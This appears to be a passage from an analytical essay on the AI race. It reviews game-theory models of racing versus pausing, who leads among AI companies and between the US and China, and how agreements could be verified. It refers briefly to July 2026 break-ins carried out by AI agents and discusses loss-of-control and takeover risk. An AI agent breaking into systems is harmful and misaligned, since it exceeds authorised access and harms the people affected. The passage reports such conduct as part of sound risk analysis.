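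A confidential channel works better. If laboratories can also send findings to defenders without the rival's knowledge, the rival speeds up after only about 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. These figures come from invented inputs and assume that nothing leaks, but they show that an advanced laboratory doesn't have to choose between staying silent and telling its competitors everything.

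A company may want to reveal a breakthrough because doing so could persuade its rival to give up. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that this benefits the company only when research is costly and the rival has not already revealed a breakthrough. A company may also exaggerate its progress, but a false boast can provoke a rival to speed up, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the missile race of the 1950s.

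### What an agreement would need to see

In all the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues, competitors choose their level of safety once and then never respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that this leaves out the possibility that a company stops because it can see that its rival has stopped. The models also leave out agreements. Armstrong and colleagues admit in a footnote that the secrecy they recommend in some cases can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

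In the models, rivals who act alone are more careful when they don't know each other's capabilities. But to enforce a treaty on precautions, they need to see each other's safety measures. These two points conflict less than they seem to, because knowing a rival's safety measures is different from knowing its capabilities.

The two-team example shows how much this distinction could matter. Suppose both teams, with enmity of 1 and μ of 1.5, have agreed to take full precautions. No disaster can happen, and each team expects a payoff of 0.5. If neither knows its own or the other's capability, a team that cheats does best by cutting safety to about 0.9, which raises its expected payoff only to 0.508. If inspectors can detect this, a penalty of 0.01 is enough to deter it.

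If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest possible team gains about 0.17 by cheating. If all capabilities are public, a team can gain much more. In this example, a team that is behind by 0.1 knows that it will lose and get nothing if both keep their word. By cutting its safety to just below 0.9, it would be sure to win, with an expected payoff of almost 0.9. Deterring this would take a penalty about 90 times as large as the one that was enough when neither team knew any capabilities.

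The best arrangement in this example is therefore an inspector who checks each team's precautions and tells the others only whether it has kept the agreement, so that no team learns who is ahead. This is harder in practice than in the example, because testing whether an AI system is dangerous usually means finding out what it can do. If a company has to delay a system after it fails such a test, rivals learn something about that system. Inspectors could limit what they publish, but governments might not trust a verdict without seeing the evidence.

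Rivals can also react to signals much weaker than an inspector's report. Ding notes that OpenAI, by its own account, started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

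## How uncertain is it who leads in AI?

The results of the race models depend on whether competitors know who is ahead. At the end of 2026, it is hard to say which American company leads, but fairly clear that the United States is ahead of China. It is much less clear who will finish first.

### First place among the companies

The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores AI models on an index that combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index on October 27, Anthropic ranked first. Google took the lead a day later with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first again.

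| Date in 2026 | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 59 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 |
| November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 62 |

Google had last held first place in April, when it tied with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 虎嗅's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese business report.

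The order also depends on the tests. On September 30, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's model tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. Four weeks later, on the new version of Artificial Analysis' index, Argon was 7 points behind. Opus 5.5 came first overall on October 27 but led only three of the nine tests, and five other models shared the remaining six, so a different choice of tests could easily have produced a different winner.

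The website Arena ranks AI models by having users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the week of November 9 to 15, two Google models shared first place, Meta was third and Anthropic fourth. New models join the ranking only after collecting enough votes, so it is always a little out of date.

### Models that only their makers have seen

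Public rankings leave out models that companies have not released. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gave outsiders a rare look at figures for some of these models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to OpenAI, which had published similar figures two weeks earlier.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports scores from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, 3 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4. But in November Anthropic also had an unreleased model that scored 186.3. That was 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, more than twice Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI. In September it already had an unreleased model that scored 181.8, higher than the model it released two months later.

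OpenAI had an unreleased model in November too, and Anthropic does not know how it would score. It would have to score almost 10 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra to match Anthropic's best. That would be a larger step than Anthropic's own step from Fable 5.2, which is weak evidence that Anthropic was ahead. The evidence is weak because Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with the settings customers get. Google had not published comparable figures.

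OpenAI published its unreleased model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). But OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its figures can't be compared with Anthropic's, and loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in the later stage, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index, so a rival that judged by loss would have ranked them in the wrong order.

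Outsiders have also tried to judge the companies by the computing power they use, and have usually guessed too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心. California and New York use that figure as a threshold in their laws on advanced AI. The largest Claude models may still have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan's explanation is that better methods now account for most of the growth in what models can do. Anyone who overestimated Anthropic's computing power therefore probably underestimated its methods, which are harder to see from outside.

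Companies are not sure of their own position either. They know how their own models score, but have a much vaguer idea of how fast their research is progressing. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it.

Some of this ignorance may not last. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI companies, and proposes that they report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. If all the leading companies did so, they would know much more about one another, which could make a close race more dangerous.

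### How far behind is China?

Most measurements of the gap between the two countries compare closed American models with open-weight Chinese ones. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from an index that Artificial Analysis designed to track models over time on a single scale. On December 3, Kimi scored 337 on this index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach Kimi's score.

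The lag depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The lag also reflects openness as much as nationality. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads by about three months among open-weight models.

The gap between open-weight models and the leader is wider on harder or less familiar tests. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October and based more of it on questions that developers cannot see in advance, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately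 or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle new problems.

The gap also varies by task. On October 27 Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on a test of work in a computer terminal, but it answered only 37 percent of a set of very difficult questions, compared with 68 percent for Opus 5.5. The gap is small on Arena, where the highest-rated Chinese model was 39 points below the leader in November. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time.

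All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points on its index between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, and its best unreleased model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. At that pace, 6.9 points is about three and a half months of progress. If Chinese companies had no similar unreleased models, the real gap in November was about twice what Raschka measured, but they may well be holding back models too.

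Chips could help the American lead last longer than the scores suggest. If a leading model takes fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a country with limited access to advanced chips may still be able to train one. But Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. So although chip counts are a poor guide to which country has the better model today, they are more useful for judging which can try more ideas.

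Distillation can make the gap look small without giving a trailing company the ability to lead. A company that relies on it can stay close to the leader, but has no better model to copy once it catches up.

A government might also have a secret project, or have stolen more than its rival realises. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023. Secrecy also keeps officials from knowing everything their own side knows, so an intelligence estimate of the gap could be wrong about either country. Still, every public measurement puts the United States ahead, and China would need a large secret programme to be in the lead.

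### Being ahead and finishing first

A lead today matters less if the finish is far away. Suppose that each month one side randomly gains or loses, typically, a month's worth of progress on the other. These swings partly cancel out, so after T months the typical total swing is √T months, or about 4.9 months after two years. If the swings follow a normal distribution, the chance that the leader finishes first is Φ(L / √T), where L is its lead in months and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

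| Lead today | Finish in 6 months | Finish in 2 years | Finish in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 58% | 54% | 53% |
| Three months | 89% | 73% | 65% |
| Eight months | over 99% | 95% | 85% |

The size of the swings is made up, and the results depend on it. If the swings were half as large, a three-month lead would win a two-year race 89 percent of the time. But a two-week lead adds very little to the leader's chance of winning under either assumption. If three companies are that close together, the leader's chance is nearer to one in three than one in two.

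Research sometimes advances in large jumps. Google had gone more than seven months without a new full-sized model when it released Argon, which scored 23 points more than its predecessor and put Google back among the top three. Drexler expects more surprises. New methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, and as AI makes experiments cheaper, researchers have more reason to try unfamiliar designs. In the two-year example, a laggard three months behind that found a method worth five months of progress would immediately be two months ahead.

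A developer that overtook the leader with a new method would stay ahead only if it could keep the method secret. If the method leaked, the former leader could adopt it and might get more out of it with its larger stock of chips. The best protection against a surprise is therefore the ability to copy it quickly and use it at scale, which favours the United States over China but gives little advantage to one large American company over another. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the leader's advantage could also grow every month, in which case the table would understate the leader's chances.

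### Do the competitors think they will win?

Competitors with equal chances may still refuse to make a deal if each expects to win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made this idea famous in *The Causes of War* (1973). He argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which is stronger, and end when fighting has led them to agree.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why sensible leaders would need to fight to find out who would win. War is destructive, so both sides would do better to compare what they know and settle on the terms that fighting would have produced. He answered that they have reasons to hide or distort what they know. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan could not correct their belief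 by revealing its plans, because the plans would work only if Russia was unprepared.

AI companies have the same problem, since they can't prove they are ahead without giving away part of their lead. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's report because it might help competitors.

Later theorists doubted that optimism alone can cause a war. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued that a rational leader who sees that the enemy is also willing to fight should wonder what the enemy knows. If both sides started with the same beliefs and either can avoid the war by settling, this doubt should lead one of them to settle. The argument is less reassuring about AI, because one side can start a race even if the other prefers restraint.

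Public statements offer only weak evidence of overconfidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced that system as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." On release day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored it 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1. But OpenAI's claim was an advertisement, and its managers may have had good private reasons for confidence, because that month the company also had a stronger, unreleased model, which had produced its Millennium Prize proof.

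Companies' actions are better evidence. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. A company would be unlikely to do this if it expected a six-week delay to lose it the race. Anthropic may have been confident in its lead or thought that a short lead matters little. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become until the companies are better at monitoring them. Neither company is acting as if it were certain to win, though a leader might also want limits that keep its rivals behind.

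Trump has said that the United States leads "by a lot". Whether the measured lead of eight months supports him depends on what counts as a lot. Bessent's warning about what would happen if China pulled ahead suggests less confidence. Chinese leaders have not made a similar claim for China. In its published plans, China promises only to explore paths to AGI, and Zhang and Du describe a government worried about falling further behind. So the two governments do not seem to disagree much about who is ahead. They may still disagree about who will finish first, since a country that knows it is behind can expect to catch up. Xi's reported rejection of a slowdown could reflect that expectation, or just a fear of being stuck in second place.

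The assumption that nobody knows who will win therefore fits the leading American companies quite well, because first place changes hands within weeks and nobody outside a company knows what it has in reserve. The assumption fits the United States and China less well. In the earlier example, a side refused an equal-terms agreement if it put its chance of winning above about 64 percent. With two years to go, the United States would have a 73 percent chance of winning if it led by three months, and a 95 percent chance if it led by eight. It would have a reason to accept equal terms only if it thought that the finish was many years away, that Chinese researchers might make a breakthrough Americans could not copy, or that racing was more dangerous than the example assumes.

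## When is racing still the best reply to a shared danger?

The risk of a disaster that would ruin both countries may give each a selfish reason to stop racing. Even the United States, which leads by some months, might prefer a slowdown to winning and being ruined. Game theorists have shown that a large enough danger makes a pause the best choice under some assumptions about what happens when one side stops, and that the size of the danger makes no difference under others.

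### How the case for racing can defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this is what would make a race so dangerous.

A technology that could disarm China would give China a reason to attack American data centres before the technology was ready. The United States would be safe if China didn't notice the project, but then the two countries would not be racing, and a project that large would be hard to hide. China might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but only in a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Security good enough to stop China from keeping up by stealing the research would also give it more reason to attack.

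A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for anyone to catch up, which also leaves researchers the least time to develop new methods of control. Even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy by giving the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best to hold back if its rival does. They assume that states care above all about survival and do not want to conquer anyone. For such a state, winning is no better than nobody building superintelligence, so racing while its rival holds back only adds danger. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake, as the American government officially does in AI, would have a further reason to race.

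Even a state that only wants to survive may race if it distrusts its rival. In one example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it regards as fatal whether or not China keeps control. By these estimates, the United States has a 90 percent chance of surviving if it builds and an 80 percent chance if it stops, so it builds. Stopping would be the better choice only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one.

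Yet Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. In their illustrative payoffs for a trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. With those payoffs, holding back is better whenever the chance that the rival will hold back is above 11 percent.

The two examples differ in how dangerous it is to race alone. Suppose the lone racer also faces a 30 percent chance of a ruinous war and a 20 percent chance of tyranny at home. Its chance of avoiding all three dangers is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50 percent, so it should stop if it is just over 50 percent sure that its rival will stop too. Weak inspections are therefore enough to justify stopping only if racing is very dangerous even without a competitor.

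Katzke and Futerman expected inspections to be fairly easy because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, but they conceded that better algorithms could change this. Kaplan's figures on how little computing power many of Anthropic's models needed suggest that this is already happening.

### How bad does the disaster have to be?

During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than running that risk. He considered extinction worse than defeat, whereas in the 90 percent example the two are equally bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show how much depends on this ranking.

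Two states compete to build superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C to both. W, the winner's advantage, corresponds to enmity in the earlier models. If W is 1, defeat is worth 0, and a C of 3 puts disaster three times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

Each state either pauses, developing its system slowly and with complete safety, or races, with a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. A state that races gains a 0.15 lead in capability over a rival that pauses. The more capable state usually wins, but luck also matters. The chance of winning follows the same curve as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with 1/σ in place of decisiveness.

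In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two states always succeeds in building superintelligence, so σ measures how much luck affects which one does. They call σ technological uncertainty and describe it instead as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Suppose two states, A and B, are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If A races while B pauses, A's chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but 15 percent of those victories cause a disaster that ruins both countries. A therefore wins safely 69.5 percent of the time and causes a disaster 12.3 percent of the time, so racing is worth 0.695 − 0.123C. Racing is worth less than pausing when C is above about 1.6.

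If B is racing, A needs a much stronger reason to pause, because pausing cuts A's chance of winning to 18 percent but lowers the total risk of disaster only from 15 to 12.3 percent. Pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

| Value to A | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
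| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is 1 and a trust dilemma when C is 3. When C is 10, each state pauses whatever the other does. So fear of a common disaster can be enough to make a selfish state pause, but moderate fear works only if each state trusts the other to pause too.

The general thresholds are as follows. A state pauses in reply to a pause if

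C > W × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1

and in reply to racing if

C > s × W × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1

Here s, the chance that a racer's system is safe, is 0.85, and B is (1 − s)/σ. P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A leader has a high P, so both its thresholds are low. It will probably win anyway and has little to gain from cutting corners. A laggard's thresholds are higher because it has more ground to make up.

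### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these results for different gaps in capability.

| Leader's advantage | Both race | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
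| 0.4 | never | never | below 4.1 | above 4.1 |

Roussel and colleagues find that a race is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level. The table suggests a more precise version. Exactly equal rivals can sustain a pause at a lower C than any others, but they can also remain stuck in a race at a C of 8. By contrast, rivals with a gap of about 0.13 are certain to race unless C is above 3.1, the highest such threshold for any gap. That gap is almost the same as the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, so the laggard can just about catch up by cutting corners, and the leader cannot safely ignore that threat.

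Real competitors can be placed roughly in the table. If precautions take about six weeks, the minimum delay Amodei announced in November, the leading American companies are close enough together to be in the dangerous part. The United States and China are months apart, which puts them closer to the bottom rows.

In those rows the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing, which resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to use up a lead on safety. With an advantage of 0.2 and a C of 2, pausing cuts the risk of disaster from 15 percent in a joint race to about 6 percent, but it also cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 percent to 62 percent.

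A pause is easier to justify when luck matters more. If σ doubles to 0.2, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning to only 68 percent. The threshold for a joint pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the threshold for pausing while the rival races falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

### Not knowing who is ahead

In this model, both states know exactly who leads and by how much. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, not knowing the gap makes competitors more careful. Roussel and colleagues suspect it would also make a pause easier, but they leave the question for later work.

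In a small extension of the model, one state is ahead by 0.2, but each thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Racing alone raises a state's average chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent. A joint pause is stable when C is above 0.7 and is the only equilibrium when C is above 2.0. If both states knew who led, a joint pause would require a C above 3.6. Ignorance makes a pause easier to sustain because the state that is behind does not know that it has to catch up.

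Real governments may not think their chances are even. If each is convinced that it leads by 0.2, each prefers a joint pause to racing alone at any value of C, because it expects to win the slower, safer contest too. If each is convinced that it trails by 0.2, neither will pause unless C is above 3.6, and a joint race remains an equilibrium until C reaches about 16. Mutual optimism can prevent a deal that divides the prize, but it makes both sides more willing to accept a pause that leaves each with the chances it thinks it has. For this kind of agreement, it is more dangerous for both sides to make the mistake of thinking they are behind than of thinking they are ahead. Aschenbrenner's advice to assume an all-out Chinese effort encourages the more dangerous mistake.

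Trump is confident of America's lead but rejects a slowdown. This fits the model if he expects China to race whatever America does, or thinks the risk of disaster is far below 15 percent.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 15 percent figure is an informed guess that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The median forecast for extinction alone was often around 5 percent. These surveys asked about AI in general, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much of the danger a pause would remove.

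The model assumes that a pause removes all of the risk of disaster. If careful development still carried a 5 percent risk and racing brought the same gain in speed, a pause would reduce the risk by less, so the disaster would have to be worse to justify pausing. The threshold for a joint pause between equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

Nobody can measure C either, and what matters is the value governments put on it. Roussel and colleagues argue that this value is rising, citing the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. Most of this happened before the Trump administration made winning the race official policy. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns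 for a ban on superintelligence. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a popular account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the team concedes that investment and official rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more benefit than danger in racing.

### When the size of the disaster cancels out

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) starts from a puzzle. Investors usually do well to delay an irreversible decision when the outcome is very uncertain, because they can learn more by waiting. Yet the United States and China are speeding up on AI despite enormous uncertainty about it.

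In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. V is the value of the prize, S is the share that goes to the state that comes second, and I is the cost of deployment. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a loss of D. The state that deploys first expects

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other state expects

SπV − (1 − π)D

The same expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a state subtracts the second line from the first to find out what it gains by going first, D disappears:

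(1 − 2S)πV − I

Suppose the prize V is 100, I is 10, S is 0 and π is 0.85. If D is 900, going first is worth −60 and coming second is worth −135, so a state gains 75 by going first even though it expects to lose by deploying. If D is 9,000, going first is worth −1,275 and coming second −1,350, so the difference is still 75. The states go first whenever the prize is above about 12, but when D is 900 they expect to gain from deploying only if the prize is above about 171. Tan calls the range between these two figures the suicide region.

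This result depends on what a state thinks will happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of a disaster, so waiting prevents nothing. But if the rival would also wait, the state should compare −60 with the value of a pause, in which nobody suffers a disaster and either state can still deploy later. Any state that expects to lose by deploying would then prefer to wait.

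The gain from waiting together can be large. In Tan's formula for safety, π is 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research produces results. Raising π from 0.85 to 0.95 takes about 58 percent more research time. With D at 900, the first state would then expect to gain 40 instead of losing 60.

Tan contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where a larger D does discourage a first strike. An article from the Lowy Institute makes the same contrast for policymakers and calls mutual destruction in the AI race "merely a baseline condition". But the two calculations assume that waiting keeps the peace in the nuclear case and means losing to the rival in the AI case. If waiting meant peace in both cases, D would matter in both. Tan treats them differently because the threat of retaliation makes each nuclear power fairly sure that the other will not strike first.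 AI competitors have no equivalent, so they would need some other way to be sure of each other's restraint.

### When more danger means more speed

The danger can even encourage racing if each competitor thinks it is more careful than the others. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 0.85 probability of being safe and its rival's has a 0.80 probability. The expected losses no longer cancel, and the gain from going first rises by (0.85 − 0.80) × D, which is 45 if D is 900 and 450 if D is 9,000. Tan calls this the saviour premium and notes that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified competing partly as a way to keep less responsible people from leading.

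Each of the three can believe it is the most careful, even though they can't all be right. Under the same formula, a state that thought its rival was safer would have less reason to race, but none of these three seems to think that about its rivals.

Tan therefore makes a different prediction from Roussel and colleagues about what would follow a limited AI disaster that served as a warning. In Roussel's model, a joint pause would become easier if governments concluded that a full disaster would be worse than they had thought. In Tan's, the race would continue unless governments also changed the rewards, and the saviour premium could speed it up. The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents did too little damage to test how governments would respond to a serious disaster.

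One of Tan's two suggestions for changing the rewards is for a regulator to make developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. Only the state or firm that went first would lose its deposit, so the loss would not cancel out. The deposit would have to be twice D to match the full social cost. Nobody could pay that if D were the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits could discourage less serious disasters.

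The other remedy is to share the prize. In the numerical example, the gain from going first disappears only when the loser's share reaches about 44 percent. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, going first would still bring a gain of 32.5. A modest windfall pledge would not be enough, because the danger has cancelled out and only the small cost of deployment holds the states back.

### Does one side's pause make anyone safer?

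The model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) contains both results. Each of two countries either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Each country loses the same amount, c, whether one or both accelerate.

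Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, joint restraint is stable. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 24. If c is 30, each country gets 60 from joint restraint but only 54 from accelerating alone, so neither wants to break a joint pause.

But a joint race is also stable, however large c is. With c at 1,000, two accelerating countries each get −940. A country that slowed down alone would get −964, because it would still suffer the full harm and would also be more likely to lose. In this model, the prospect of a bigger disaster can help sustain an existing pause, but it never gives one country a reason to stop while the other continues.

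In Roussel's model, racing is also the best reply to a racing rival if a state that pauses has no chance of winning. This may be closer to a real moratorium, since a country that has stopped building superintelligence is unlikely to finish first. The risk is then 15 percent whether one state races or both do. With equal states and W at 1, a joint pause is stable if C is above 2.3, but no value of C makes it worthwhile to pause alone. In the original version, a large enough C makes pausing alone worthwhile because the state that pauses might still win and would then build a safe system. Roussel and colleagues therefore differ from Tan in assuming that one side's pause lowers the total risk.

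*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) isolates the assumption about whether developers' risks add up, using a game about AI systems that design their own successors. Simple numbers reproduce its results. Suppose going ahead is worth 1 to a developer, and the risk of an accident means an expected harm of 1.5 to everyone. If the risks add up, a second developer adds another 1.5 of expected harm. Each developer then loses 0.5 by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both stop even without an agreement. If the risks do not add up, a developer whose rival is going ahead faces the 1.5 anyway and gains 1 by going ahead too. It still does better to stop if its rival stops, so the game is a trust dilemma. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* suggests that the real situation is probably somewhere between these two cases.

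However, risks that add up do not always help. If the expected harm is only 0.75, each developer gains 0.25 by going ahead, but each loses 0.5 if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risks did not add up, both could go ahead and gain 0.25 each.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares racing alone with a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state prefers the pause when the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. How bad losing would be does not affect this threshold, because nobody loses during the pause and a lone racer always wins. Losing matters in Roussel's model because one side still wins after both have slowed down. An agreement to build nothing may therefore be easier to keep than an agreement to build slowly, as long as each side is sure that the other has stopped.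 In a reply to a reader, the author adds that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, a state might want to stop even when its rival does not.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any precaution that slows a country's progress therefore makes it less secure, so both countries take too few. But the formula has no term for a shared disaster, so it cannot show whether fear of one would stop them from racing.

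There are good reasons to think that a pause by one AI developer would lower the total risk. Each careless developer adds another chance of an accident like the July break-ins. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate this way could create conditions for cooperation. A leader's pause could also slow the laggards that copy its methods or train on its models' outputs. If the leader paused for a few months and this delayed everyone by one month, researchers everywhere would have an extra month for safety work.

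A laggard's pause would have less effect than a leader's, since fewer competitors would copy it. If the most careful developer pauses while the others keep their pace, the winner is more likely to be careless, so the pause could raise the total risk. This is the fear behind the saviour premium.

### Conditions that favour restraint

- A disaster is much worse than defeat. Roussel and colleagues' equal states can sustain a joint pause only if C is above 1.6. If defeat were as bad as disaster, they would both race.
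- Winning brings little more than losing. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 in the same example, a joint pause is possible when C is above 0.8.
- Cutting corners does little to decide the winner. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, raising the slower country's chance from 20 to 40 percent reduces the danger needed to support a pause from 24 to 8.
- Neither side is sure that it is behind. This follows from the extension of Roussel's model in which the states do not know who leads.
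- Each developer that stops removes part of the danger. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, a large enough danger then stops each developer even without an agreement.
- Each side can tell that the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma depends on this. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while the rival is still far from being able to deploy, but thinks it could cause a last-minute sprint once a laggard sees that its rival is about to finish.

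## Can a slowdown hold when rivals can hide their progress?

A company that has promised to slow down can keep racing in secret until its rivals find out, and by then it may have a lead they cannot erase. The monitoring lag is the time between a competitor's advance and its rivals' discovery of it. Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh show how long this lag can be before a slowdown fails. Hidden progress is more often a danger when companies watch one another and respond, though in models where rivals act alone and never respond to each other, knowing less can make them more careful.

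### When pacing pays

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, between 0 and 1. Capabilities are safe up to the limit of what safety research can handle. Once the more advanced firm passes that limit, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk grows as the firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means staying at the limit and advancing at speed g.

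A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β, or 1. If both pace, they grow at g times that rate, or 0.5. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, to each firm's profit growth rate.

Fudenberg and Koh compare this extra growth with the "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race worth as much to a firm as the actual race, where the danger changes over time. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, a firm gains more from racing than from pacing, even when both firms race. Either firm would then break a joint slowdown, so pacing cannot last.

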